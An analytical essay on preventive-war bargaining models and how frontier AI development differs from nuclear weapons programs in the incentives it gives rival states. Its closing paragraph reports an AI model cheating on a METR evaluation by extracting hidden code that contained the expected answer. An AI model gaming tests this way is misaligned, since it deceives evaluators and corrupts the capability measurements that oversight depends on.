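# How frontier AI investment differs from a nuclear weapons program, and what the differences do to rivals' incentives to stop it

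## How proliferation models explain a decision to attack a weapons program

A preventive attack strikes a rival while it is still fairly weak, to stop it from becoming strong. Political scientists who study such attacks have paid special attention to nuclear weapons programs. A bomb gives its owner a great deal of power in a short time, but developing one can take many years, during which an enemy that notices the program can still destroy it.

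People in government and industry now talk about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, in much the same way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the recommendation as a sign that many Americans believe a race with China has begun. They note that states have gone to war to stop a rival's decisive gain in power, but on the whole they doubt that any would do so over AI, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end a rival's program, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.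 However, they think a state that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

How much weight such doubts deserve depends on how closely a worried rival thinks an AI program resembles a bomb program. The two differ in four large ways. A bomb brings a sudden gain in power, whereas AI models have so far improved from one release to the next. A government decides to build a bomb and pays for it, but private companies direct most frontier AI and raise much of the money themselves. A bomb effort is usually a single program with a few plants that an air force can locate, while several companies in more than one country are developing frontier AI at once. Finally, only armed forces have a use for warheads, but companies sell their AI models to banks, hospitals and students.

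The investing state is the one whose program, public or private, would increase its power. The preventing state is the rival that decides whether to stop or slow that program. Prevention ranges from export controls to war. The proliferation models deal with the violent end of that range, the preventive attack, which is the use of force, sabotage or cyberattack before the investing state's new capability is available.

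### The puzzle of costly wars

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers a theory of why governments choose war even though it destroys things that both sides want. If two states can foresee roughly how a war would go, they could instead agree on a settlement that reflects the likely result and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

In Fearon's illustration, two players must divide $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to either player. Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each player more than that leaves both better off than fighting. This bargaining range narrows as war becomes less costly, but it always contains some split as long as war costs something, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and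 the players can divide the prize finely enough.

So something must stop states from finding the bargain or from keeping it. One possible obstacle is a disagreement about who would win. If both players feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would not disagree like this, so the disagreement must come from information that one side has and has reason to hide. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had far better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but it could hardly prove its strength to the Russians without giving the plan away.

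Another possible explanation for war is that the two sides want something they can't divide, such as a throne or a holy place. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed why this alone doesn't explain war. The two sides could avoid war by drawing lots for the throne, with the same odds of winning as in a war, but they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

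Like Powell's loser, a rising power has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself now to refrain from using the strength it will have later. In this literature, a power shift is a change in what each state could win by fighting, and therefore in what it can demand in peace.

Suppose a state expects to be much stronger next year. Its rival, which is still ahead, could attack now and secure a good result. To prevent the attack, the rising state must offer the rival at least as much as it would win by fighting. Conceding everything it has this year may not be enough, so the rising state may also have to promise concessions in later years. But by then it could get more by threatening war than by keeping its promises, so it would break them. The rival foresees this and attacks while it is still stronger. Both states would have preferred the deal to war if a court could have enforced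 it.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. In 1914, German leaders worried about what Russia's growing military power would let it do in the Balkans at Austria-Hungary's expense. Russia might well have wanted to promise moderation, but such a promise was hardly worth proposing, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this reasoning made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

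The declining state cannot keep its word either. If it could bind itself to fight next year over any new demand, the rising state would gain nothing by making demands, and the declining state would have no need to attack this year. But both states know that next year the declining state will prefer giving way to fighting a stronger enemy.

A rising state can sometimes make itself safer by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let others gain some too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem for AI, which is how the United States could credibly promise its adversaries not to abuse a decisive advantage from the technology. The paper finds that this promise would be hard to make credible to adversaries who were very confident that the advantage was coming and that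 America would abuse it, though perhaps feasible with a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. It finds better prospects with adversaries who are unsure of both, because modest reassurance might keep their fear below the level at which they would attack.

Powell's general condition is that a state fights when the power shift from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save. This also explains some wars over first-strike advantages and strategic territory. A state that passes up the chance to strike first gives its opponent the advantage of surprise, which amounts to a power shift. Similarly, a state that cedes a fortified mountain pass becomes less able to resist the next demand.

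In the German example, Russian power grows whatever Germany threatens to do, so the shift is exogenous. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid shifts instead result from military investments. These shifts are endogenous, because a government chooses to invest and a threat could deter it. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives two examples. In the 1980s the Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American one, but neither country built nuclear weapons or a powerful military, and the United States never treated them as security threats. Iran has not been gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build a bomb would transform the relationship by making Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time.

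When the shift is a choice, the investing state must consider what its rival will do if it notices the investment, so one state's dilemma becomes a game between two states.

### The game, move by move

Debs and Monteiro's basic model lasts two periods. In each of them the two states divide a pie worth 1.

1. The investing state decides whether to invest in a new capability, at a cost k. The capability will be ready only in the second period, and this delay is what gives the rival a chance to act.
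2. The preventing state watches for signs of the investment. If there is one, it sees it with probability p, the detection probability. If there is none, it sees nothing.
3. The preventing state either attacks or offers its rival a share of the pie.
4. The investing state accepts the offer or fights over it.
5. In the second period the preventing state makes another offer. The investing state now has its new capability if it invested and its rival did not attack.

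In this game, the preventing state detects an investment only if the rival has made one. If it detects nothing, it cannot tell whether the rival has not invested or has hidden the work well.

Each state has a war payoff, which is the share of the pie it can expect from fighting, minus the damage. The preventing state makes the offers and offers no more than it must, so in peacetime the investing state receives exactly its war payoff. The new capability raises that payoff by an amount Δ, so the investing state gets a better offer in the second period without having to fight. States care somewhat less about the future than about the present, so a gain in the second period counts for δ times its size, where δ is the discount factor. The effect of the investment is therefore δΔ.

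The remaining quantity, C, is the cost of prevention, meaning the total value that a preventive attack destroys. It equals 1 minus the sum of the two states' war payoffs before any investment. The preventing state bears all of this loss because it would otherwise have kept the whole surplus from peace. Three conditions then determine the outcome.

- Investing does not pay if δΔ ≤ k. The new capability is worth less than it costs, so there is no program and no war.
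- Attacking does not pay if δΔ ≤ C. An attack would destroy more than the power shift would take away, so the preventing state puts up with the program even when it can see it.
- Detection deters investment if (1−p)δΔ ≤ k. The investment pays off only when it escapes notice, which happens with probability 1−p, and that chance is too small to justify the expense.

The last condition matters only when δΔ is larger than C, because a rival with no reason to attack can't deter the other state from investing. In the online appendix to *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) prove that war can occur only if all three conditions fail, meaning that the program is worth having, it is worth attacking, and the investing state has a decent chance of hiding it.

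### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the investing state's war payoff is 0.3 before the investment and 0.7 after it, the preventing state's is 0.5, δ is 0.9, and k is 0.05. The effect of the investment is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the cost of prevention is 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. These values serve as a baseline for changing one thing at a time.

Suppose the preventing state knows that its rival has invested. If it does nothing, it keeps 0.7 of the pie now and 0.3 later, which comes to 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.97. If it attacks, it gets 0.5 now and keeps 0.7 later, which comes to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.13, so it will attack. The margin of 0.16 is the difference between δΔ and C.

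The investing state can make the same calculation. If it invests and is attacked, it gains nothing and loses the 0.05 it spent. If it is not attacked, it gains 0.36, before subtracting the same 0.05. Investing is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of avoiding an attack exceeds 0.05/0.36, or about 14 percent. Once p reaches about 0.86, the threat of attack deters the state from investing, and both states live in peace on the terms the preventing state likes best.

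Now let p be 0.5. If the preventing state attacked only after a sighting, its rival would always invest, since half of all investments would go undetected. But if the rival always invested, the preventing state would attack even without a sighting. And if the preventing state always attacked, the rival would gain nothing by investing and would stop, which would remove the reason to attack. So neither state can settle on a fixed plan. In equilibrium, each state randomizes with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

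After silence, the preventing state is indifferent between attacking and holding back only if the chance of a hidden program is C/δΔ, which is 0.2/0.36, or about 56 percent. This requires the investing state to invest with probability 0.71. The investing state is indifferent between investing and not investing only if the preventing state holds back after silence with probability 0.28, because 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.36 is about 0.05, the cost of investing.

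In 357 of a thousand hypothetical pairs of states in this position, the preventing state sees an investment and attacks. In another 464 it sees nothing but attacks anyway, hitting a real program in 258 cases and finding no program in 206. That makes 821 wars, a probability of about 0.82, and a quarter of them are against a state that had not invested. The remaining 179 pairs stay at peace, and in 99 of them the investing state obtains its new capability.

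Few real rivalries end in war four times out of five, so the figure is not a realistic forecast. It is more useful for showing how the chance of war changes with p. The following values come from the same formulas, with everything else held fixed.

| Detection probability p | Chance of investment | Chance of attack after silence | Chance of war | Share of wars against a state that had not invested |
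|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Debs and Monteiro prove that better information lowers both the probability of war and the share of wars that are mistaken, but in this example the two fall at very different rates. As information improves from none to p = 0.75, the probability of war hardly changes, while the share of mistaken wars drops from 44 percent to 9 percent. Over this range, better intelligence mostly changes who is attacked. At about p = 0.86, war disappears. A government that pays for better surveillance of a rival may therefore see little drop in the chance of war for a long time, and could easily conclude that surveillance does not help.

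The chance of war in this uncertain region is 1 − k/(pC + (1−p)δΔ). Raising C, the preventing state's loss from fighting, makes war slightly more likely as long as C stays below δΔ. At p = 0.5, for example, raising C from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the probability from 0.82 to 0.85. A preventing state with more to lose from fighting tolerates more suspicion, so its rival invests more often and more investments come to light. Once C exceeds δΔ, the preventing state no longer attacks, and the probability falls to zero. Lowering k, the cost of investment, raises the chance of war throughout the region.

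In the two-period game, the preventing state has no way to pay its rival not to pursue the capability. Debs and Monteiro also analyze a version without a fixed end, in which it can offer generous terms for as long as it sees no program. This sometimes works, but a state that pays every year for its rival's restraint has a new motive to attack, since an attack would end both the program and the payments. If the payments needed to buy restraint are too large relative to the cost of a war, the arrangement collapses, and this can happen even between very patient states.

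### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro chiefly want to explain the American invasion of Iraq, and they put their case to a wider public in *What Caused the Iraq War* (2013), published on a political science blog. In the game's terms, Iraq was the investing state and the United States the preventing state. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein was pursuing nuclear weapons. As Kocher notes, he was not, which puts the war among the quarter that hit a state with no program. The theory offers an explanation that does not assume stupidity or bad faith. If a government could have hidden a program and would have gained a great deal from one, its rival may attack without conclusive evidence, and may be rational to do so.

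A comment beneath Kocher's essay quotes the political scientist David Lake, one of the model's critics, as asking where the uncertainty was when practically everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. In the model, a state can be certain only after a positive sighting, and positive sightings are never wrong, so the model can't account for officials who were certain and mistaken. Either the officials were less sure than they sounded, or their certainty came from somewhere else, perhaps from a habit of reading ambiguous reports in the most alarming way.

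William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, argued that imperfect information could not explain the Iraq war, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting started. In the two-period game, a state can decline to invest but cannot prove this by allowing inspections, although it would clearly want to if the alternative was an attack. An explanation of the war based on this game must also account for why Saddam's offer failed. Washington may not have believed it, or may have wanted something besides disarmament.

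A writer in the Washington Monthly asked how a strike on a few Iranian nuclear sites could be too costly, as Debs and Monteiro hold, if occupying Iraq for most of a decade was not. The same writer doubted that the theory could explain the occupation, since occupying and democratizing Iraq was part of the plan from the start. That objection concerns C, and it is fair, because an administration that wanted only to remove a possible weapons program had less costly options. Lake added that a rational model can predict a war without correctly explaining it.

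These objections don't undermine the game's logic, but they make Iraq a poor test of it. The case shows that a state can suffer a preventive attack over a program it does not have, though we can't tell from it how much a careful weighing of hidden risks contributed to the decision to attack.

### Shifts that no threat can deter

Detection keeps the peace in this game because it can deter the decision to invest. If the preventing state were certain to detect any investment (p = 1), the investing state would know that an attack would follow. It would therefore not invest, saving its 0.05 and accepting its 0.3.

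The result reverses if the investing state has no decision to make, and both sides know that its war payoff will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 whatever anyone does. In Powell's version, the bargaining goes on forever and a war settles the dispute for good, so the totals are larger than in the two-period game, but the payoffs in each period can stay the same. If the declining state fights at once, it gets 0.5 in every period, which adds up to 5.0 at a discount factor of 0.9. If it waits, the most it can hope for is the entire pie in the first period, worth 1, and 0.3 in every later period, worth another 2.7 today, for a total of 3.7. The rising state could not close the gap even by giving up everything for one period, so the declining state attacks, even though both sides have full information and neither has made a mistake.

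With identical payoffs and perfect information, then, an endogenous shift in power produces peace where an exogenous shift of the same size would produce war. Debs and Monteiro do not dispute this arithmetic, but they argue that historically, shifts large and fast enough to satisfy Powell's condition have seldom come from economic growth, which is usually too slow, and nearly always from deliberate investment. Kocher found this reassuring about the United States and China, because China had already crossed the nuclear threshold in 1964 and could not do so again. The only other route he saw to a sudden Chinese gain was a navy able to operate around the world, which would take decades to build in plain sight and so give the United States ample time to deter it. He did not list AI, which has features of both kinds of shift. Particular people decide to train each model, but much of the money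 and knowledge behind it comes from the ordinary growth of an industry.

Each of the four differences between frontier AI and a bomb program affects particular parts of the calculation. The calculation also includes the duration of prevention, N, the number of periods for which an attack keeps the capability from being built.

| A bomb program | Frontier AI | Inputs that change |
|---|---|---|
| Power arrives in one jump | Models improve release by release | Δ, the gain at stake in any one period |
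| A government decides and pays | Companies decide and raise the money | k, and whether a threat reaches the people who decide |
| Little civilian value | The same models serve paying customers | k, because sales repay the cost; C, because an attack destroys commerce too; p, because military and civilian work look alike |
| One program to hit | Many developers in several countries | N, because others can carry on; C, because there are more targets |

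## When growth in small steps removes the reason to attack

In the baseline example, the preventing state attacks because it would lose 0.36 if its rival gained the new capability, while an attack destroys only 0.2. Suppose the same gain arrives in five equal steps, so that the investing state's war payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.38, then to 0.46, and so on up to 0.7. The preventing state loses 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 from each step, much less than the 0.2 an attack would destroy. On this argument, a technology that improves a little at a time is safer than one that arrives all at once, because the next improvement never justifies a war.

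Whether AI grows this smoothly is an empirical question. Even if it does, the argument is incomplete, because a government may also care about the steps after the next one.

### Conceding territory one slice at a time

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) gives the argument its best theoretical support. In its model, two states repeatedly divide a territory. In each period, one state moves the border, and the other either accepts the change or goes to war. A war eliminates one state, and each side's odds of winning depend on how much land it held in the previous period. Losing land in one period therefore makes a state weaker in the next, which creates a commitment problem.

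Fearon proved that two states bargaining over land will not fight over the first acre if the odds of winning a war change continuously with the land held, the states can divide the land as finely as they like, and neither enjoys gambling. The demanding state can then always find a demand small enough that its opponent is just willing to grant it. The opponent gets another period of peace on the land it keeps, in exchange for a slightly weaker position afterwards. The demanding state also prefers this to a war, which would destroy part of what it hopes to gain.

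Each concession can be very small. Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that a war would cost the conceding state the value of holding the whole territory for one period. Fearon's formula multiplies this cost by (1−δ)², so the conceding state gives up 1 percent of the territory in each period. If it starts with half the land, it loses all of it in about fifty periods, without a war. If land had no effect on the military odds, the state would give up 10 percent at once and nothing more. It concedes far more slowly when land does affect the odds because it fears later demands.

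So peace in this model can be very bad for one of the states, depending on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. If a little more land makes a state much more likely to win, the smaller state shrinks until it has nothing, or almost nothing. If it makes only a small difference, the border settles near the middle, because as a state gives up land, the value it places on its remaining land rises faster than its power falls.

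War becomes possible again when a small gain in territory sharply changes the odds of winning. Fearon imagines two capitals with a river halfway between them. A state that holds its own bank can defend itself, but once it loses that bank, its enemy can quickly overrun the rest. If one state is strong enough to be dissatisfied with a border at the river, its opponent may therefore fight rather than let it cross. War can also break out if the states cannot divide the land finely enough. However small the smallest possible slice is, a state that cares enough about the future will fight rather than hand it to a dissatisfied neighbor.

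### Slow shifts that still lead to war

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, also modeled states with full information, and allowed the balance of power to go on shifting for any number of periods. In this model, even a fairly slow shift can cause a preventive war if it persists, and the war may come only after a delay.

The five-step example shows how slow growth can remove the reason to attack. Suppose both states know that all five steps will come, whatever either of them does short of an attack. To keep the arithmetic simple, payoffs are counted only once, in a final period after the last step. An attack destroys 0.2 whenever it comes. It prevents the remaining steps but cannot undo the earlier ones.

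| Time of attack | Loss from the remaining steps | Cost of prevention, C | Net gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step one | 0.360 | 0.2 | 0.160 |
| Before step two | 0.288 | 0.2 | 0.088 |
| Before step three | 0.216 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Before step four | 0.144 | 0.2 | −0.056 |
| Before step five | 0.072 | 0.2 | −0.128 |

A state that looks only one step ahead never attacks, because it would lose 0.072 from the next step and 0.2 from a war. By the end it has lost 0.36, and it would have attacked to prevent that loss if it had come all at once. A forward-looking state attacks before step one and gains 0.16, as in the baseline. If something holds it back, it can still gain by attacking before step two or step three. After that, its rival's remaining growth is too small to be worth a war.

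Dividing a shift in power into small steps does not change a state's incentive to attack if the state foresees the whole shift and gets nothing in the meantime. The simple version of the small-steps argument therefore assumes a short-sighted government.

In the table, waiting only hurts the preventing state, so the table does not show why a war might come late. Delay makes sense when growth is slow at first. Suppose the game goes on forever, and both states know that the investing state's war payoff will stay at 0.3 for nine periods and jump to 0.7 in the tenth. Until the jump, the preventing state keeps 0.7 of the pie in each peaceful period, whereas a war would bring it only 0.5. It does best to stay at peace for eight periods and attack in the ninth. After the long peace, the war would look sudden to an outsider, although neither government had learned anything new.

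### Who sets the pace

Fearon and Krainin disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about where the growth comes from. In Fearon's model, a state gains power only by gaining land. Its opponent can fight rather than give up the land, so the state has to keep each demand small enough for the opponent to accept. In Krainin's model, power shifts on a fixed timetable. The rising state cannot slow its growth to reassure its rival, and can only offer the rival a larger share of what they are dividing while the growth continues.

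Whether that compensation is enough depends on how much time passes between the steps. The endless version of the game shows this because the two states also receive something in every period along the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting at once is still worth 5.0 to the preventing state. If it waits, it can take the whole pie for five periods, worth about 4.1, and then 0.3 in every later period, worth about 1.8 today. The total is 5.9, so it prefers peace. With a discount factor of 0.99, fighting at once is worth 50 and waiting is worth at most 33.4, so the preventing state attacks before the first step, even though no single step would be worth a war at either discount factor. The preventing state switches from peace to attack at a discount factor of about 0.935.

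A high discount factor can mean that a government is patient or that the steps follow one another quickly, leaving the states little time to benefit between them. Gradual growth favors peace when it is slow, but a technology can improve quickly even in very small steps. If the rising state will gain a decisive advantage within a year, it makes little difference whether the advantage arrives in five steps or fifty. If the same gain takes several decades, that state has much more time to compensate its rival.

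The rising state might also give away some of its future strength, as in the old practice of compensation. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) showed that two fully informed states never fight if they can trade the sources of their power, such as weapons programs or troop positions, as easily as they trade territory. This is true however large or fast the expected shift in power is.

However, such trades are often difficult, and Chadefaux names domestic politics and the interests of third parties among the obstacles. Chadefaux also found that Fearon's peaceful result requires both states to care equally about the future. Bargaining can fail if they don't, or if more than two states take part. One of Chadefaux's examples of a state limiting its own ability to attack is France's decision on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops back ten kilometers from the German border, days before the two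 countries went to war.

### Stopping just short of a war

The five steps in the table happen regardless of what anyone threatens. Suppose instead that the investing state decides on each step separately, at a cost of 0.01 per step, and that its rival is certain to notice. The same numbers then produce a quite different outcome.

The outcome is easiest to work out backwards. Once three steps are complete, the investing state can safely take the last two, because the preventing state would lose only 0.144 more, which is not worth an attack. Allowing step three would therefore mean losing 0.216 over the last three steps, so the preventing state would rather attack. The investing state knows this and stops after step two. The preventing state therefore loses only 0.144 from the first two steps and allows them.

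The investing state ends up with a war payoff of 0.46 without a war. With a single large investment, the threat of attack would have kept that payoff at 0.3. Small steps keep the peace here by letting the investing state take part of what it wants.

Strategists call this approach salami tactics. *Salami Tactics*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have got his rivals to cut away their own parties slice by slice. The article defines the tactic as a series of limited moves, each presenting an adversary with an accomplished fact too small to provoke major retaliation. The adversary must then either accept the loss or start a dangerous conflict to reverse it.

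In the article's formal model, a rival accepts such a move when retaliating would hurt it more than losing the present and future influence it expects to save. Its guess about future moves can therefore matter more than the current move. In the five-step example, a rival that believes the first step is the last expects a loss of 0.072, while a rival that expects all five steps expects a loss of 0.36. An expanding state therefore has good reason to present every gain as its last. It may also pretend that a move was a mistake, or the work of private citizens, and withdraw if it meets resistance.

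### Waiting for better information

Governments seldom know how far a rival's growth will go. Suppose step one is certain, the other four steps will follow only with probability q, and the preventing state will learn before step two whether they will. If it attacks now, it loses 0.2 whether or not the growth would have continued. If it waits, it loses 0.072 from step one but avoids a pointless attack if the growth stops there.

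Waiting is better when 0.2 × (1−q) is larger than 0.072, or when q is below 0.64. A state that had to attack now or never would attack if q were above about 0.44. When q is between 0.44 and 0.64, the prospect of learning more is enough to make the state wait, though it may still attack later if the news is bad.

This is a better argument for the safety of gradual growth than comparing 0.072 with 0.2, because it works even for a government that looks far ahead. A state whose rival grows in steps can wait and learn a good deal while suffering the loss from only one step, whereas a state that waits to see how large a single jump is will already have suffered the whole loss.

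But the information has to come in time. If the preventing state learns only after step three whether the growth is continuing, the information is useless, since the remaining 0.144 does not justify an attack. The state would therefore have to decide at the start, and would again attack at any probability above 0.44. So a rival that can hide its progress for a while may make an early attack more likely, even though its steps are small.

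Delay can also make a rival suspicious. Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, modeled a state whose opponent cannot tell whether it is stalling talks while it grows stronger or has met with an ordinary delay. At first this uncertainty can prevent a war that certainty would have caused. But innocent delays rarely happen many times in a row, so each new delay makes the opponent more suspicious, until it attacks. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian diplomats explained their slow replies to Japan by illness in the royal family and the Emperor's holiday plans. The Japanese put up with this for months before concluding that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces in the region.

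### Watching a bomb program advance

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a bomb program that takes an unpredictable time to complete. The program has to clear two technical hurdles, such as enriching uranium and then building a working device. In each period, a rival that could attack to stop it either learns which stage the program has reached or learns nothing.

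If attacking even a late-stage program would not be worthwhile, the preventing state never attacks, and without a deal its rival eventually gets the bomb. Otherwise, the preventing state tolerates the program at first. It attacks when it discovers that the program has cleared the first hurdle, or when too much time has passed without news.

The longer a program goes without producing a bomb, the more likely it is to have reached the late stage, but how fast and how far that likelihood rises depends on which hurdle is harder. Suppose the program has a 30 percent chance per period of clearing the first hurdle and a 10 percent chance of clearing the second. By Bas and Coe's formula, the chance that it has reached the late stage is 28 percent after one period without a bomb, 77 percent after five, and 94 percent after ten. But if the second hurdle is easier, with a 50 percent chance per period,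 the figure never rises above 43 percent, because a program that had reached the late stage would probably have produced a bomb by then, and everyone would know.

An attack based on silence is premature if the target has made less progress toward a bomb than its enemy feared. Such a target is still trying to build one, unlike the victim of a mistaken war in Debs and Monteiro's game.

In the model, a program that advances faster may be less likely to succeed, because the preventing state gives it less time. Better intelligence makes the preventing state more patient, and if its intelligence was poor before, that patience can raise the chance that its rival gets the bomb. An earlier version of the work, Coe and Bas's *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, also considers programs with more than two stages and finds that they would behave in much the same way, as long as discovery would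 lead to an attack at one stage but not at an earlier one.

So a program can advance through many small stages without invalidating the standard theory. However, in Bas and Coe's model only the program advances gradually. The balance of power stays the same until the bomb is finished, and then it shifts all at once. While the program is at an early stage, the preventing state's only risk in waiting is that the program will succeed unexpectedly fast, so it can hold back until the bomb seems close.

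When every step brings power of its own, this patience is a mistake. The preventing state loses 0.072 with each step it lets pass, and by the time the program is nearly complete, it has too little left to save for an attack to be worthwhile. A government that had learned from nuclear programs to wait for the late stage would never attack a rival that grew this way. To attack at all, it would have to act early, when the evidence was weakest.

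Progress also improves the terms an investing state can get for agreeing to stop. In a later paper on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe argue that states are most likely to reach a deal when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early deal and continue its program.

### Where to draw a line

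A threat of attack works best when the investing state knows exactly what will trigger it. States can disagree about the trigger even for a bomb program, which ends in a recognizable weapon. Altman and Miller point out that a government could forbid a rival to enrich uranium, build a weapon or test one, and that a determined proliferator can try to exploit the weaknesses of each red line.

Iran is the best-known case. President Obama's red line was an Iranian weapon, while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, set his at the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias trace this disagreement to Netanyahu's technical assumption that a certain quantity of highly enriched uranium was practically equivalent to a bomb. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes a later American envoy who warned Iran against getting "too close for comfort", which left Tehran to guess where the limit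 was.

The problem is worse with gradual growth. In the version of the five-step example where the investing state chooses each step, the line falls at step three. That step looks like all the others and adds the same 0.08. It matters only because it is the last point at which the preventing state would lose more from the remaining steps than from an attack. To find it, a government has to know how many steps remain, how much each will add, and what an attack would destroy.

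A small error about C can lead a state to misjudge where the line falls. If C were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the line would fall at step two. An investing state that still believed C was 0.2 would take step two, expecting its rival to tolerate it, and the rival would attack because it expected all the other steps to follow. The two governments would then be in a war that neither wanted, though neither had been careless given its own estimate.

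The preventing state cannot solve this by announcing an earlier line. With C at 0.2, a threat to attack over step one is not credible, because the preventing state will prefer to let that step pass and rely on its threat to attack over step three. A threat to attack over step four is not credible either, because by then only 0.144 is left to save, which is less than C.

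## How sudden and how large a power shift from AI would be

A technology's capabilities, its usefulness to an army, and the bargaining power it gives its owner over a rival can grow at very different rates. A common comparison mixes these up by saying that a country either has the bomb or does not, while AI gets a little better with each release. Only bargaining power enters the model, as Δ, so Δ may be small after a sudden technical advance or large after years of steady improvement.

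### The leap in explosive power

As a technology, the atomic bomb was a sudden advance. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how much TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. By this measure, the most powerful explosive before 1945 was hexanitrobenzene. At the rate of progress from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, it would have taken about 7,000 more years to reach Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Under other assumptions about the earlier trend, the jump is still equal to more than 3,000 years of progress. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT in 1940. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as effective.

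The first atomic bombs brought no such leap in cost-effectiveness. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost roughly $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 including a share of the whole Manhattan Project's cost, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. AI Impacts warns that this evidence is weak, partly because the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of the weapon.

Grace also distinguishes the leap in explosive power from the chain reaction, which people often have in mind when they compare AI to nuclear weapons. The bomb is so powerful because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. The chain reaction involves a different kind of discontinuity, in which a pile of fissile material does almost nothing as engineers add to it, then quickly becomes extremely reactive once it reaches a critical size.

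### Countries that almost have a bomb

Nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly without having built one, blurs the line between having the bomb and not having it. Japan has no bomb, but it owns tons of separated plutonium and launches its own satellites, so an enemy planning a long war against Japan could not assume it would remain without one.

Governments also disagree about which event makes a country nuclear-armed. India exploded a device in 1974, called it peaceful, and declared itself a nuclear power only after further tests in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though foreign governments have assumed for decades that it does. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before disclosing that they had existed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a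 device before 1967, so India can never qualify. The different red lines that Obama and Netanyahu drew for Iran partly reflected the same disagreement.

A state with nuclear latency has gained some power before it assembles a weapon, so a rival gains less by attacking to stop the last step. Suppose latency provides 0.1 of the baseline gain of 0.4, since a latent state could finish a bomb during a long crisis. That leaves 0.3 for the last step. Stopping it is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to the rival, still more than the 0.2 an attack would destroy. If latency provides half the gain, stopping the last step is worth only 0.18, so the rival does not attack.

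A state with its first bomb is also still far from having a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after absorbing a first strike. China tested a bomb in 1964 but needed decades to build forces it could expect to survive an American attack, and its bargaining power probably kept growing during that time. Nuclear capability is therefore less binary than it is in the simple models. But a test explosion at least marks a date that everyone can observe, and no event in AI development has done the same so far.

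### A steady climb that became steeper

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by a nearly constant 14 points a year. It began rising faster when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

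The individual steps in Epoch's data are also small. Thirteen reasoning models held the record between September 2024 and June 2026. The biggest gain, about 6 points, came between the first two. After that, no record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, and the uncertainty interval around a recent model's score is often about 6 points wide. No release since early 2025 stands out as a clear leap on these scores alone. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports later scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which continue the upward trend.

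METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, instead measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For models released since 2023, that length has doubled about every 131 days, nearly a sevenfold increase each year. But METR has few tasks left that the newest models fail, which makes further progress harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

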